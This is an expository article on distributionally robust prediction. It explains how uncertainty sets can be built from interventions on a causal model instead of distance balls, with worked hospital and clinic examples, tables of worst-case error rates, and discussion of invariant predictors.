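# Building uncertainty sets from plausible interventions in a causal model

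## What is an uncertainty set, and why build one from interventions?

In statistics and machine learning, an uncertainty set is a collection of probability distributions that a predictor may face in use, whose designer wants to protect against the worst of them. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which studies the decisions that do best under the least favourable distribution in such a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the term "ambiguity set" and credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Many methods include every distribution that is close to the training data by some statistical measure, while others include only the distributions that would arise if specified parts of a causal model changed.

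### From one hospital to another

Suppose a large city hospital trains a model to estimate how severe a patient's infection is from the patient's age, the dose of a drug taken before admission and the reading of a blood marker. A small rural hospital then adopts the model, but its patients are older, the local doctors prescribe differently, and its laboratory measures the marker with a different machine. In *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case, in which the ages of diabetic patients differ between a city hospital and a rural one. In *Causality-oriented robustness*, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) consider the task of predicting heart rates in a new hospital using intensive-care records from several others.

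Write $X$ for the covariates, $Y$ for the outcome, $P$ for the distribution of the training data and $\ell$ for a loss such as the squared error. A predictor with parameters $\theta$ has the training risk

$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X,Y;\theta)],$$

its expected loss on patients like those of the city hospital. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the $\theta$ with the smallest average loss on the training records. A low value carries no guarantee for the rural distribution. With an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ in hand, the designer can compute the worst-case risk instead and minimise that:

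$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X,Y;\theta)].$$

The minimax problem is to choose the predictor whose largest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{U}$ is smallest. Singh and colleagues describe it as a game in which one player picks the predictor and the other picks the distribution. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $P$, the problem reduces to minimising the training risk.

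The formula does not weight the members of $\mathcal{U}$ by probability. Even a distribution that could never occur, if it is the worst in the set, alone determines the value that the designer minimises. The choice of distributions therefore matters more here than it would in an average. The data alone cannot settle which distributions to include. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the environments that supplied the data (ten countries, say) from the much larger class in which the predictor has to work (every country in the world).

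### Distance balls

The standard way to build an uncertainty set is to choose a statistical distance $D$ and a radius $\rho$, then include every distribution within that radius of $P$: $\mathcal{U}=\{Q: D(Q,P)\le\rho\}$. Such a distance ball protects against different distribution shifts depending on the choice of $D$.

An f-divergence compares two densities through their ratio. It has the form $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(q/p)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0; the choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ratio $q/p$ acts as a weight on each training case, so moving to another distribution in the ball means counting some patients more heavily and others less. The ball can therefore represent a hospital with the same kinds of patient in different proportions, but not one with new kinds. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) points out that a Kullback–Leibler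 ball around the observed data allows no probability outside the observed points. If the oldest patient in the city records was 85, a ball of any radius excludes every distribution that gives some probability to a patient of 90.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how far apart the data points lie. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that put probability on values nobody has recorded. It is useful when the concern is small shifts in the data, such as a marker reading that drifts by a few units for every patient.

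Much of this machinery was developed for a different problem, sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues describe radii that shrink to zero as historical data accumulate, until the set contains only the true distribution. This makes sense for sampling error, because more data reduce it. But more records from the city hospital do not make the rural hospital any more similar to it, so a designer worried about a real shift has to keep the radius above zero and choose its size on other grounds.

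*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large ball may contain shifts that the data-generating process cannot produce, while a small one may miss the shifts that matter. Suppose that age follows a bell curve, and that severity, given its causes, follows another. Moving the mean of either curve by $m$ standard deviations gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $m^2/2$. To include a rural population whose mean age is two standard deviations higher, the radius must therefore be at least 2. The same ball then includes a hospital in which every infection is two standard deviations more severe, although the patients have the same ages and took the same doses. Reducing the radius to 1 would exclude both that hospital and the older population.

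Each added variable lets the ball extend in more directions, and Shen and colleagues warn that the resulting predictions can be overly conservative, especially in high dimensions. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) give two examples of implausible things a ball may contain, negative ages and unrealistically large changes in the outcome given the covariates. The second example applies to both Wasserstein and f-divergence balls, but the first applies only to Wasserstein balls, since an f-divergence ball of the kind above cannot include ages absent from the data.

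### When the ball gives ordinary training back

An f-divergence ball can fail more completely in classification. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that worst-case training over such a ball tends to produce a classifier fitted to the training distribution, which is what the method was meant to improve on.

The reason is easiest to see with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The opponent moves weight from the correctly classified cases to the mistakes, as far as the radius allows. Since every mistake has the same loss, the worst-case error depends only on how many mistakes there were to begin with. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by training error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%.

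In practice people train with smoother surrogate losses, such as the logistic loss. For a broad class of these, and assuming an unrestricted family of predictors and full knowledge of $P$, Hu and colleagues showed that the worst-case solution again makes the decisions that are best for the training distribution. With finite data and a restricted family, they showed only that, for predictors that output a single score, any stationary point of the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss mostly adds sensitivity to outliers. These results don't rule out using the ball in regression, where the training loss is also the test loss and a steeper one can bring real protection. The theorems also don't cover Wasserstein balls.

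On "adult", one of Hu and colleagues' benchmark datasets, ordinary training misclassified 15.3% of test cases and ball-based training 15.4%. Under the worst class reweighting they allowed, both methods misclassified 30.4%. They attributed ball-based training's failure to the opponent's freedom to weight every data point separately. They then sorted the data into categories and let only the proportions of the categories change. With this change, error under the worst reweighting fell to 19.1%, while ordinary error rose to 18.7%.

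### Worst-case training over groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea under the name group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). The designer divides the training data into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_gP_g$ whose weights sum to one. The expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture is therefore a single group, and the minimax problem reduces to minimising the largest group loss.

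This protects against any change in the proportions of the groups. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, a network trained in the ordinary way classified hair colour correctly in 94.8% of test cases but in only 41.1% of the worst group. Group DRO with early stopping raised accuracy in the worst group to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy to 91.8%. Without early stopping or some other strong regularisation, the network fitted every group in the training data almost perfectly, so the worst-case objective had nothing left to improve and accuracy in the worst group stayed at 41.1%.

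Group DRO's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training groups. If two training hospitals have mean ages of 50 and 60, every mixture of them has a mean age between 50 and 60, so a hospital with a mean age of 70 is outside the set. Shen and colleagues derived the corresponding result for linear causal models. When one training environment has perturbations at least as strong as all the others in every direction, group DRO protects against test perturbations only up to the strength of that environment. It has no parameter for extending this protection to stronger perturbations. Adding one would require some account of what a stronger version of the same change looks like, which a list of groups doesn't provide.

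### Causal models and the ways they can change

A structural causal model supplies it. The model has one equation for each variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the infection example, let $A$ be age, $D$ the dose, $Y$ the severity and $M$ the blood marker:

$$A:=N_A,\qquad D:=f_D(A,N_D),\qquad Y:=f_Y(A,D,N_Y),\qquad M:=f_M(Y,N_M).$$

In the model's graph, arrows run from $A$ to $D$, from $A$ and $D$ to $Y$, and from $Y$ to $M$. Each equation is a mechanism. When the noise is independent of the direct causes, the conditional distribution of a variable given those causes describes the same mechanism. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment in which the right-hand side produces the left, so changing the dose alters severity, but changing the marker machine does not. An ordinary equation that fits the data has no such direction. Yang and colleagues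 note that one distribution is not enough to test the causal reading, which must come from subject knowledge, experiments or differences among environments.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest as they were. There are several kinds of change, applied here to the dose.

| Intervention | New equation for the dose | What might happen in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | $D:=d_0$ | A protocol gives every patient the same dose |
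| Soft | $D:=\tilde f_D(A,N_D)$ | A new guideline ties the dose more closely to age |
| Shift | $D:=f_D(A,N_D)+\delta$ | Every patient receives $\delta$ more than before |

An older patient population is a soft intervention on $A$ because it replaces one distribution of ages with another. A shift intervention is a particularly simple kind of soft intervention, and it has an obvious measure of size.

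Suppose doctors gave frail patients larger doses, frailty also worsens infections, and nobody recorded frailty. Frailty is then a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of a covariate and the outcome. It enters both $f_D$ and $f_Y$, so a high dose in the records partly indicates a frail patient. Under the fixed-dose protocol, dose no longer indicates frailty, so the observed relation between dose and severity changes even though the mechanism for severity stays the same.

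### Why the other mechanisms stay put

The idea that one mechanism can change by itself is old in econometrics. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called it autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. His example is a car on a flat, dry road, where you can measure an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed. That relation is enough for driving at a prescribed speed, but it may break down if any working part of the car changes, because it depends on all of them. The laws of friction, by contrast, describe one part regardless of what happens in the others.

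Haavelmo's formal version takes a system of $m$ equations and replaces one function. The other $m-1$ equations still hold, by definition. But if an analyst has solved the system and kept only the formulas that express each dependent variable in terms of the outside variables, that one change may make several of the formulas wrong. Haavelmo called relations derived from two or more equations "confluent".

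The blood marker is a small example of this. If severity has variance 1 and the marker equals severity plus independent noise, also of variance 1, the best linear estimate of severity multiplies the marker reading by 1/2. If the rural laboratory's machine has noise of variance 3, the right multiplier is 1/4, so the city model's multiplier is twice as large as it should be. Only $f_M$ changed, but the city model's estimate is wrong there because it depends on both $f_M$ and the mechanisms that determine severity.

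Bühlmann proves that if the equation for the outcome and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the outcome's direct causes, then the outcome has the same conditional distribution given those causes in every environment, however the covariates change. Hidden confounding of the kind just described violates the independence condition. Later writers also call this principle modularity, or the independence of cause and mechanism, according to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023).

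Because mechanisms are autonomous, the designer can build the uncertainty set by choosing which mechanisms may change, holding the others fixed, and including the distributions that result. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) gives an example from insurance. A company offers lower premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class, and more risk-seeking drivers sign up to get the discount. The discount changes the mechanism that leads people to take the class, but there is no comparable reason to expect a change in what makes drivers averse to risk or in what causes accidents. In the hospital example, the designer would let $A$, $D$ and $M$ vary and keep $f_Y$ fixed. The set then includes the population of older patients and excludes the hospital with inexplicably severe infections, which no choice of radius could achieve. It can also include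 a population with a mean age of 70, because the model specifies how a larger change in age would affect the other variables.

A set built from interventions relies on the causal model. If a drug-resistant strain reaches the rural hospital, $f_Y$ changes, and the set does not protect against that shift, though a sufficiently large ball would have included it. Haavelmo acknowledged that autonomy is relative to a class of changes that somebody considers reasonable, and that finding autonomous relations takes "intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

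### Protection costs ordinary performance

However the uncertainty set is built, enlarging it can raise a given predictor's worst-case risk but never lower it, because the maximum then covers more distributions. A predictor chosen to minimize worst-case risk can do no better on the training distribution than one chosen to minimize risk on that distribution alone.

An example from Shen and colleagues lets one put figures on this. There is a single covariate $X$, and $Y=2X+\varepsilon_Y$. In training, $X=\varepsilon_X$; both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5, as a hidden confounder might cause. At test time a shift intervention adds an independent amount $v$ to $X$. If the prediction is $bX$, the expected squared error comes to $1-(b-2)+(b-2)^2(1+\mathbb{E}[v^2])$. Minimising its largest value over shifts up to a given size (the square root of $\mathbb{E}[v^2]$)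 produces these predictors:

| Largest shift in the set | Best slope $b$ | Error with no shift | Worst error within the set | Error under a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training uses the correlation between the noise terms, which lowers error when nothing has changed but greatly raises it under a large shift. The slope of 2 comes from the mechanism for $Y$ alone and has the same error under any shift of $X$, but that error is a third higher than ordinary training's when nothing has changed. Singh and colleagues object to unlimited interventions because unbounded shifts are unlikely in practice, and guarding against them makes a model too conservative for the shifts that do occur. They propose bounding the changes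 with a ball that applies only to the variables expected to shift.

The trade-off is less regular on real data. On a dataset of phishing websites, the category-based method of Hu and colleagues lowered the error under the worst reweighting from 7.6% to 6.5% and left ordinary error almost unchanged (6.0% against 6.1%). On "blood", another of their datasets, it lowered worst-case error from 62.3% to 36.7% but raised ordinary error from 22.4% to 33.4%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the shift is, which the minimax problem does not take into account.

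## How does a causal model turn expected changes into a set of distributions?

If no hidden confounder links the variables, a causal model splits their joint distribution into a product with one factor for each mechanism. The factor for a variable is its distribution given its direct causes. In the infection example, with age $A$, dose $D$, severity $Y$ and marker $M$, the product is

$$p(a,d,y,m)=p(a)\,p(d\mid a)\,p(y\mid a,d)\,p(m\mid y).$$

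Choosing the intervention targets divides these factors into free ones and fixed ones. A target's factor may take a new form at test time, while every other factor stays as it was in training. Let $W$ be the set of targets, $\mathrm{pa}_i$ the direct causes of variable $i$, and $\mathcal{Q}_i$ the collection of new factors that the designer is willing to consider for it. The uncertainty set is then

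$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\prod_{i\in W}q_i(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\prod_{j\notin W}p(v_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j)\;:\;q_i\in\mathcal{Q}_i\Big\}.$$

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) split the product this way in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. They note that the fixed factors cancel from the ratio between a shifted distribution and the training one, so only the free factors need a model. In an image task, for example, a designer can study changes in background or camera type without modelling how the image depends on them.

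### A clinic with three variables

Singh and colleagues use a small graph in which a patient's age affects whether the patient gets a drug, and both age and drug affect the outcome. With $Z$ for the age group, $T$ for the drug and $Y=1$ for an adverse outcome, the product is $p(z)\,p(t\mid z)\,p(y\mid z,t)$. The numbers below are invented.

| Age group | Share of patients | Share given the drug | Adverse rate without drug | Adverse rate with drug |
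|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Old | 30% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The rate of adverse outcomes is 0.06 among young patients and 0.22 among old patients. If $q$ is the proportion of old patients, the overall rate is $0.06+0.16q$, which is 0.108 in training. This rate is the expected 0–1 loss of a predictor that never forecasts an adverse outcome, so that predictor's worst-case risk over an uncertainty set is the highest overall rate in the set.

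Suppose age is the only target. Then $p(z)$ is the only free factor, and $q$ is the only number that can move.

### Why the product has to follow the arrows

The clinic's distribution also equals the non-causal product $p(t)\,p(z\mid t)\,p(y\mid z,t)$, which fits the training data just as well. In the data, 38% of patients take the drug, and 63% of those who take it are old. If we free $p(t)$, keep the other factors fixed, and give every patient the drug, the new distribution has 63% old patients, even though prescribing cannot change patients' ages. In the causal product, the same policy frees $p(t\mid z)$, so the proportion of old patients stays at 30%. The adverse rate is then 0.13, compared with 0.163 under the non-causal product.

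Thams and colleagues describe the same fault in a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age and laboratory tests. If the designer lets the probability of ordering a test given the disease vary but fixes the distribution of age given the disease and the test order, a new testing policy changes the patients' age distribution. One can still compute the worst case over such a set, but it doesn't correspond to any change in how the hospital works.

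The causal product also tends to need fewer free factors. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), every change in a distribution comes from a change in at least one mechanism, and small changes usually affect only a few. In a non-causal product, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls "entangled", changing one mechanism can alter many factors, just as it can disrupt several of Haavelmo's confluent relations. The idea that small changes affect few mechanisms is a hypothesis about the world. It supports starting with a short list of targets, but it can't show that a particular list is complete.

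When a confounder is hidden, the set of distributions is still well defined, but the designer can't always calculate its members, because the factors involve a variable that the records lack. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but the records don't show who smokes. The model still has a factor for the probability of aspirin given smoking, which varies from hospital to hospital. Multiplying all the factors and summing over smokers and non-smokers gives the distribution of the recorded variables. Letting the aspirin factor vary therefore changes the probability of cancer given aspirin and pain, as with unrecorded frailty in the infection example.

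### Selection diagrams

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) shows how to draw these assumptions in a selection diagram. The designer starts with the causal graph and adds a square node with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ between two populations, either in its function or in the distribution of its noise. For the clinic with changing ages, the diagram has one extra arrow, pointing into $Z$.

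Pearl and Bareinboim used diagrams that compare two populations to study when the results of an experiment in one city hold in another. Subbaswamy and colleagues use the same diagrams for prediction in environments not yet known. They read a diagram as a family of distributions in which each marked factor can differ arbitrarily between environments and the other factors stay the same. This family is an uncertainty set with no limit on the size of the changes.

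Each missing arrow represents an assumption that a mechanism stays the same. In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, an experiment in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and the population of New York is older. If the diagram has an arrow into age but none into the outcome, the effect at each age is assumed to be the same in both cities, so reweighting the Los Angeles effects by New York's age distribution gives the average effect in New York.

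Their next example replaces age with language proficiency, which has no effect on treatment or outcome but reflects a patient's unrecorded age. Suppose proficiency differs between the cities. The ages may differ, in which case the average effect of the treatment may differ too. Or the ages may be the same and New Yorkers may learn the language earlier, in which case the average effect carries over unchanged. The proficiency scores look the same under both explanations, but the extra arrow in the diagram points into age in the first case and into proficiency in the second. The designer can choose the right diagram only by knowing about the two cities. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing the causal graph of one population. More recent work also requires this knowledge. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard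 setting as one in which both populations share a graph and it is known which mechanisms changed.

An arrow from a square node marks a whole mechanism, which can be too coarse. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, instead mark individual unstable arrows in the causal graph. In one of their examples, a pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk because the hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable because another hospital may admit patients differently. If admission also depended on age, the designer could mark only the asthma arrow to exclude changes in how age affects admission. When the whole mechanism may change, the designer marks every arrow into the variable.

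### Choosing the targets, the form and the size

A set is fully defined once the designer has chosen which mechanisms may change, in what form, and by how much. Each choice excludes some possible changes from the set.

Choosing the targets rules out changes in every other mechanism. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, show the effect of this on a real diagnostic model. They first let the distribution of all the model's input variables vary and looked for the 60% of patients on whom it did worst. These patients differed substantially in age from the full sample. When they let only the ordering of tests vary, given the patient information that doctors use, the worst 60% had the same age distribution as the other patients. A hospital considering a new testing policy needs the second analysis. That analysis can have a causal interpretation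 only if the patient information is enough to adjust for confounding between test orders and their consequences.

The form determines which new factors can replace the old one. The table gives some options for the dose in the infection example, where the original mechanism is $D:=f_D(A,N_D)$.

| Form | New mechanism for the dose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Any replacement | Any distribution $q(d\mid a)$ | A dose that depends on something other than age |
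| Added shift | $f_D(A,N_D)+\delta$, with the same $\delta$ for everybody | Doctors becoming less consistent, or tying the dose more closely to age |
| Altered noise | $f_D(A,\tilde N_D)$ | A new rule relating dose to age |
| Parametric change | $p_\delta(d\mid a)$, where $\delta$ is a short list of numbers | Whatever the chosen formula cannot produce |
| New incoming arrow | $\tilde f_D(A,K,N_D)$, where $K$ is kidney function | A dose that depends on a variable outside the model |

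*Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* calls a change that adds arrows to the graph a structural intervention, and allows it only if the new arrows create no cycle. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition assumes a common graph, so a designer who expects doctors to start considering kidney function should include an arrow from kidney function to the doctors' decision from the start.

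Requiring changes to take a particular mathematical form can leave every distribution possible. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe changes to a variable with finitely many values by a matrix whose entries give the probability that each old value turns into each new one. They prove that for any two distributions, some matrix turns the first into the second. If the clinic's designer allows a separate matrix for each age group, the set therefore includes every prescribing policy based on age. Using one matrix for both groups is more restrictive. It can represent a pharmacy that fails to supply a quarter of all prescriptions, but it cannot widen the gap between old patients, 80% of whom get the drug, and young patients, 20% of whom do.

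The parametric form in Thams and colleagues' laboratory example adds an amount to the log-odds of ordering a test. A single amount for all patients moves everyone's testing rate in the same direction. With separate amounts for the healthy and the sick, and no limit on either, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Separate amounts let the designer describe a more targeted change in policy, but their size must be limited to exclude policies like this one, which no hospital would adopt.

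One way to set such limits is to give each conditional distribution its own set of permitted probabilities, called a credal set. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) takes this approach. In its fictional example, a disease has three strains, only one of which is severe. The proportion of severe cases can be at most 0.1, the accuracy of the test is known exactly, and the rate of symptoms for each strain lies in an interval. The rule under study treats patients whose test result and symptoms agree. The test is positive for half of the severe cases, so the rule leaves half of them untreated whatever the symptom rate. The probability that a patient has the severe strain and goes untreated is therefore at most 0.05. Removing the cap on severe cases raises this maximum to 0.5, while widening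 the symptom interval does not change it.

Avery and colleagues likewise specify a range of plausible conditional distributions for each variable. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, still use a distance between distributions but build the structural equations into it. Earlier causal distances used only the graph, which shows which variables depend on which others but not how.

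Another option is to limit the density ratio, the factor by which the probability of any value may grow. A limit of 5/3 on the whole distribution corresponds to considering every subpopulation that makes up at least 60% of the training population. Like an f-divergence ball, the resulting set excludes values that never occurred in training. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never appear in emergency department records.

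### The worst rate in the clinic

With a ratio limit of 5/3 on age alone, the proportion of old patients can rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The worst adverse rate is $0.06+0.16\times0.5=0.14$.

If the same limit applies to the joint distribution of age, drug and outcome, the opponent can multiply the probability of every adverse case by 5/3, which raises the adverse rate to $0.108\times5/3=0.18$. One distribution that reaches this rate scales down the probabilities of all other cases by the same factor. Its patients are hardly older than before, with 33% in the old group, but the adverse rate rises from 0.30 to 0.44 among old patients without the drug and from 0.10 to 0.17 among young patients with it. Patients of the same age on the same treatment do worse, as in the hospital with inexplicably severe infections.

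This is where most of the extra 0.04 comes from. If the opponent may reweight the four combinations of age and drug by up to 5/3 but must keep the adverse rate within each, the worst rate is 0.147. The remaining 0.033 requires a change in the outcome's own mechanism. Other targets give other answers:

| What may change | Worst rate, ratio up to 5/3 | Worst rate, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.140 | 0.22 |
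| Prescribing at each age | 0.117 | 0.16 |
| Age and prescribing, each with its own limit | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| The whole joint distribution | 0.180 | 1.00 |

With no limit on age, the worst clinic has only old patients and a rate of 0.22, compared with 0.18 when the density ratio of the joint distribution is limited to 5/3. That limit excludes an all-old clinic, which needs a ratio of 3.3. A set built from interventions can therefore be more cautious than one that limits the joint distribution. Singh and colleagues restrict both which variables shift and how far, by placing a ball on the shifting variables alone. In the simple form of this method, only the marginal distribution of those variables changes, which assumes that they have no causes in the model and that there is no hidden confounding.

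A limit such as 5/3 still has to be checked against the changes it permits. In the prescribing example, a limit of 5 would allow every young patient and no old patient to get the drug, because the less common choice in each age group has probability 0.2. Thams and colleagues found the same problem in a laboratory-testing example, where the worst 20% within each type of patient corresponded to testing all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

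### When the graph is wrong

If the designer believes that age matters only because it affects prescribing, and so leaves out the arrow from age to outcome, the product becomes $p(z)\,p(t\mid z)\,p(y\mid t)$, with adverse rates of 0.163 for patients who take the drug and 0.074 for the rest. This model reproduces the training rate of 0.108 exactly, but it misses most of the increase in adverse outcomes when more patients are old. It predicts a rate of 0.119 when half the patients are old and 0.145 when all of them are, while the true rates are 0.14 and 0.22.

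We can detect this mistake in the training data. A graph without the arrow implies that age makes no difference to the outcome among patients on the same treatment, but among those who take the drug, the adverse rate is 0.20 for the old and 0.10 for the young. Pearl and Bareinboim include such conditional independences among the testable consequences of a causal model. Testing them requires data on the variable in question, and the test can only provide evidence against a graph, since different graphs may imply the same independences.

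The set that gave no protection against a drug-resistant strain had a different gap, because its causal graph lacked an arrow from a square node into the outcome. This gap is harder to detect because it concerns a place that has supplied no data. Suppose a new clinic has too few nurses, and every adverse rate there is 50% higher. Even if its patients are no older, the overall rate is 0.162, which is above the 0.14 that the designer assumed was the worst case.

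A predictor chosen for one set of interventions may also do worse than the causal predictor, which is not tailored to any set, when the test distributions come from a different set (*A causal framework for distribution generalization*, 2020). According to the same paper, improving on the causal predictor requires some reason to believe that the real interventions do not go far beyond the specified ones.

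Adding a square node for every variable would avoid the missing arrow, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that the populations would then share no mechanism, and nothing learned in one would apply to the other. In the clinic, allowing any change to the outcome's mechanism permits a rate of 1. A designer with some doubts about that mechanism can let it change within narrow bounds. If each adverse rate can rise by up to a tenth and the limit of 5/3 on age applies, the worst rate is 0.154.

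## Which predictor is best when the named variables may change without limit?

Suppose the designer has named the intervention targets and set no limit on how far their mechanisms may change. If every covariate is a target, the causal predictor, which uses only the outcome's direct causes, has the smallest worst-case risk under fairly mild conditions. If interventions cannot reach some of the outcome's effects, a predictor can also use those effects to make smaller errors with the same protection.

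### Why the causal predictor's error stays the same

Let $X_{\mathrm{pa}}$ stand for the outcome's direct causes, and let the outcome's mechanism be $Y:=g(X_{\mathrm{pa}})+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the direct causes. The causal predictor is then $f(x)=g(x_{\mathrm{pa}})$. For any distribution $Q$ that results from interventions on the covariates,

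$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-g(X_{\mathrm{pa}}))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\varepsilon^2]=\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The first step substitutes the mechanism for $Y$. The second holds because interventions on covariates leave the distribution of the outcome's noise alone.

Neither step relies on the noise being independent. Independence matters for estimation because it makes $g$ the average outcome given the direct causes, which ordinary regression can recover from training data. In the earlier example with correlated noise, regression gave a slope of 2.5 instead of the mechanism's 2.

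The additive form also matters. Without it, the causal predictor's error can vary, though only because the distribution of the direct causes varies, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) note in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. In the clinic with three variables, the causal predictor forecasts the adverse rate for a patient's age group and treatment. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), is 0.09 in training and 0.21 in a clinic where every patient is old and nobody gets the drug. The forecasts are still correct for each kind of patient, but an outcome with probability 0.30 is harder to predict than one with probability 0.05.

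### The minimax theorem

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) states that a constant error is no larger than necessary, at least for linear causal models and an uncertainty set that contains all interventions on the covariates. The coefficients with the smallest worst-case squared error are then those in the outcome's own equation. The paper cites a theorem that Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved for invariant sets in general in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*.

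The theorem assumes that, given some set $S$ of covariates, the outcome has the same conditional distribution in every training environment and in the test environment. In the main version, the outcome must also be a linear function of $X_S$ plus noise that is independent of $X_S$ and has the same distribution everywhere. An extension drops the linearity and compares all continuous predictors. Let $\mathcal{Q}_S$ contain every distribution in which $Y$ given $X_S$ behaves as it did in training, subject to a technical condition on densities. Then the conditional mean $f_S(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$ solves

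$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_S}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

If no intervention changes the outcome's mechanism and there is no hidden confounder, the direct causes form such a set, and $f_S$ is the causal predictor.

The proof compares $f_S$ with any rival predictor that also uses the remaining covariates. For any distribution $Q$ in the set, the opponent can keep the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ but draw the remaining covariates independently of both. The new distribution still belongs to $\mathcal{Q}_S$. Because the remaining covariates now carry no information about the outcome, the rival's error is at least as large as that of $f_S$, which ignores them and has the same error as under $Q$. So the rival's worst-case risk cannot be lower. In the infection example, the opponent would replace the laboratory's marker readings with plausible values drawn at random.

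Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also give a case in which the invariant set is the better choice on average. They add one covariate equal to $\gamma Y$ plus noise, where $\gamma$ differs between environments. If the values of $\gamma$ are drawn independently with mean zero, a linear regression on all covariates in the pooled training data has an average error in new environments at least as large as that of $f_S$. If the mean is not zero, the pooled regression can have a lower average error unless $\gamma$ varies enough.

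Like Singh and colleagues, Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider protection against unlimited interventions too conservative, and their own method limits the shifts.

Another weakness of the minimax theorem is that it holds for every invariant set $S$, each with its own family $\mathcal{Q}_S$ of distributions. If the overall distribution of the outcome never changes, even the empty set is invariant, and the theorem then implies that predicting the mean is optimal over all distributions with that same outcome distribution. Kühne and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't determine which invariant set the designer should use, and that $\mathcal{Q}_S$ may contain shifts that the allowed interventions cannot produce.

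### Why direct causes can be too few

The opponent in the proof can scramble every covariate outside $S$. In a real hospital, some of those covariates may be safe. Suppose the infection records also include body temperature $W$, which rises with severity, and the amount $K$ of a fever reducer that the patient takes for other reasons:

$$Y:=g(A,D)+\varepsilon,\qquad W:=Y-K+\eta,\qquad M:=Y+\zeta.$$

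The three noise terms and $K$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1 in the training hospital. Age, dose, use of the fever reducer and the marker machine may all change, but the way in which infection raises temperature stays the same. These are the expected squared errors of the best linear adjustments to $g(A,D)$, fitted in the training hospital:

| Covariates used | Training hospital | Variance of $K$ rises to 9 | Marker reads 6 units high |
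|---|---|---|---|
| Age, dose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age, dose, temperature | 0.67 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| Age, dose, temperature, fever reducer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All five | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.33 |

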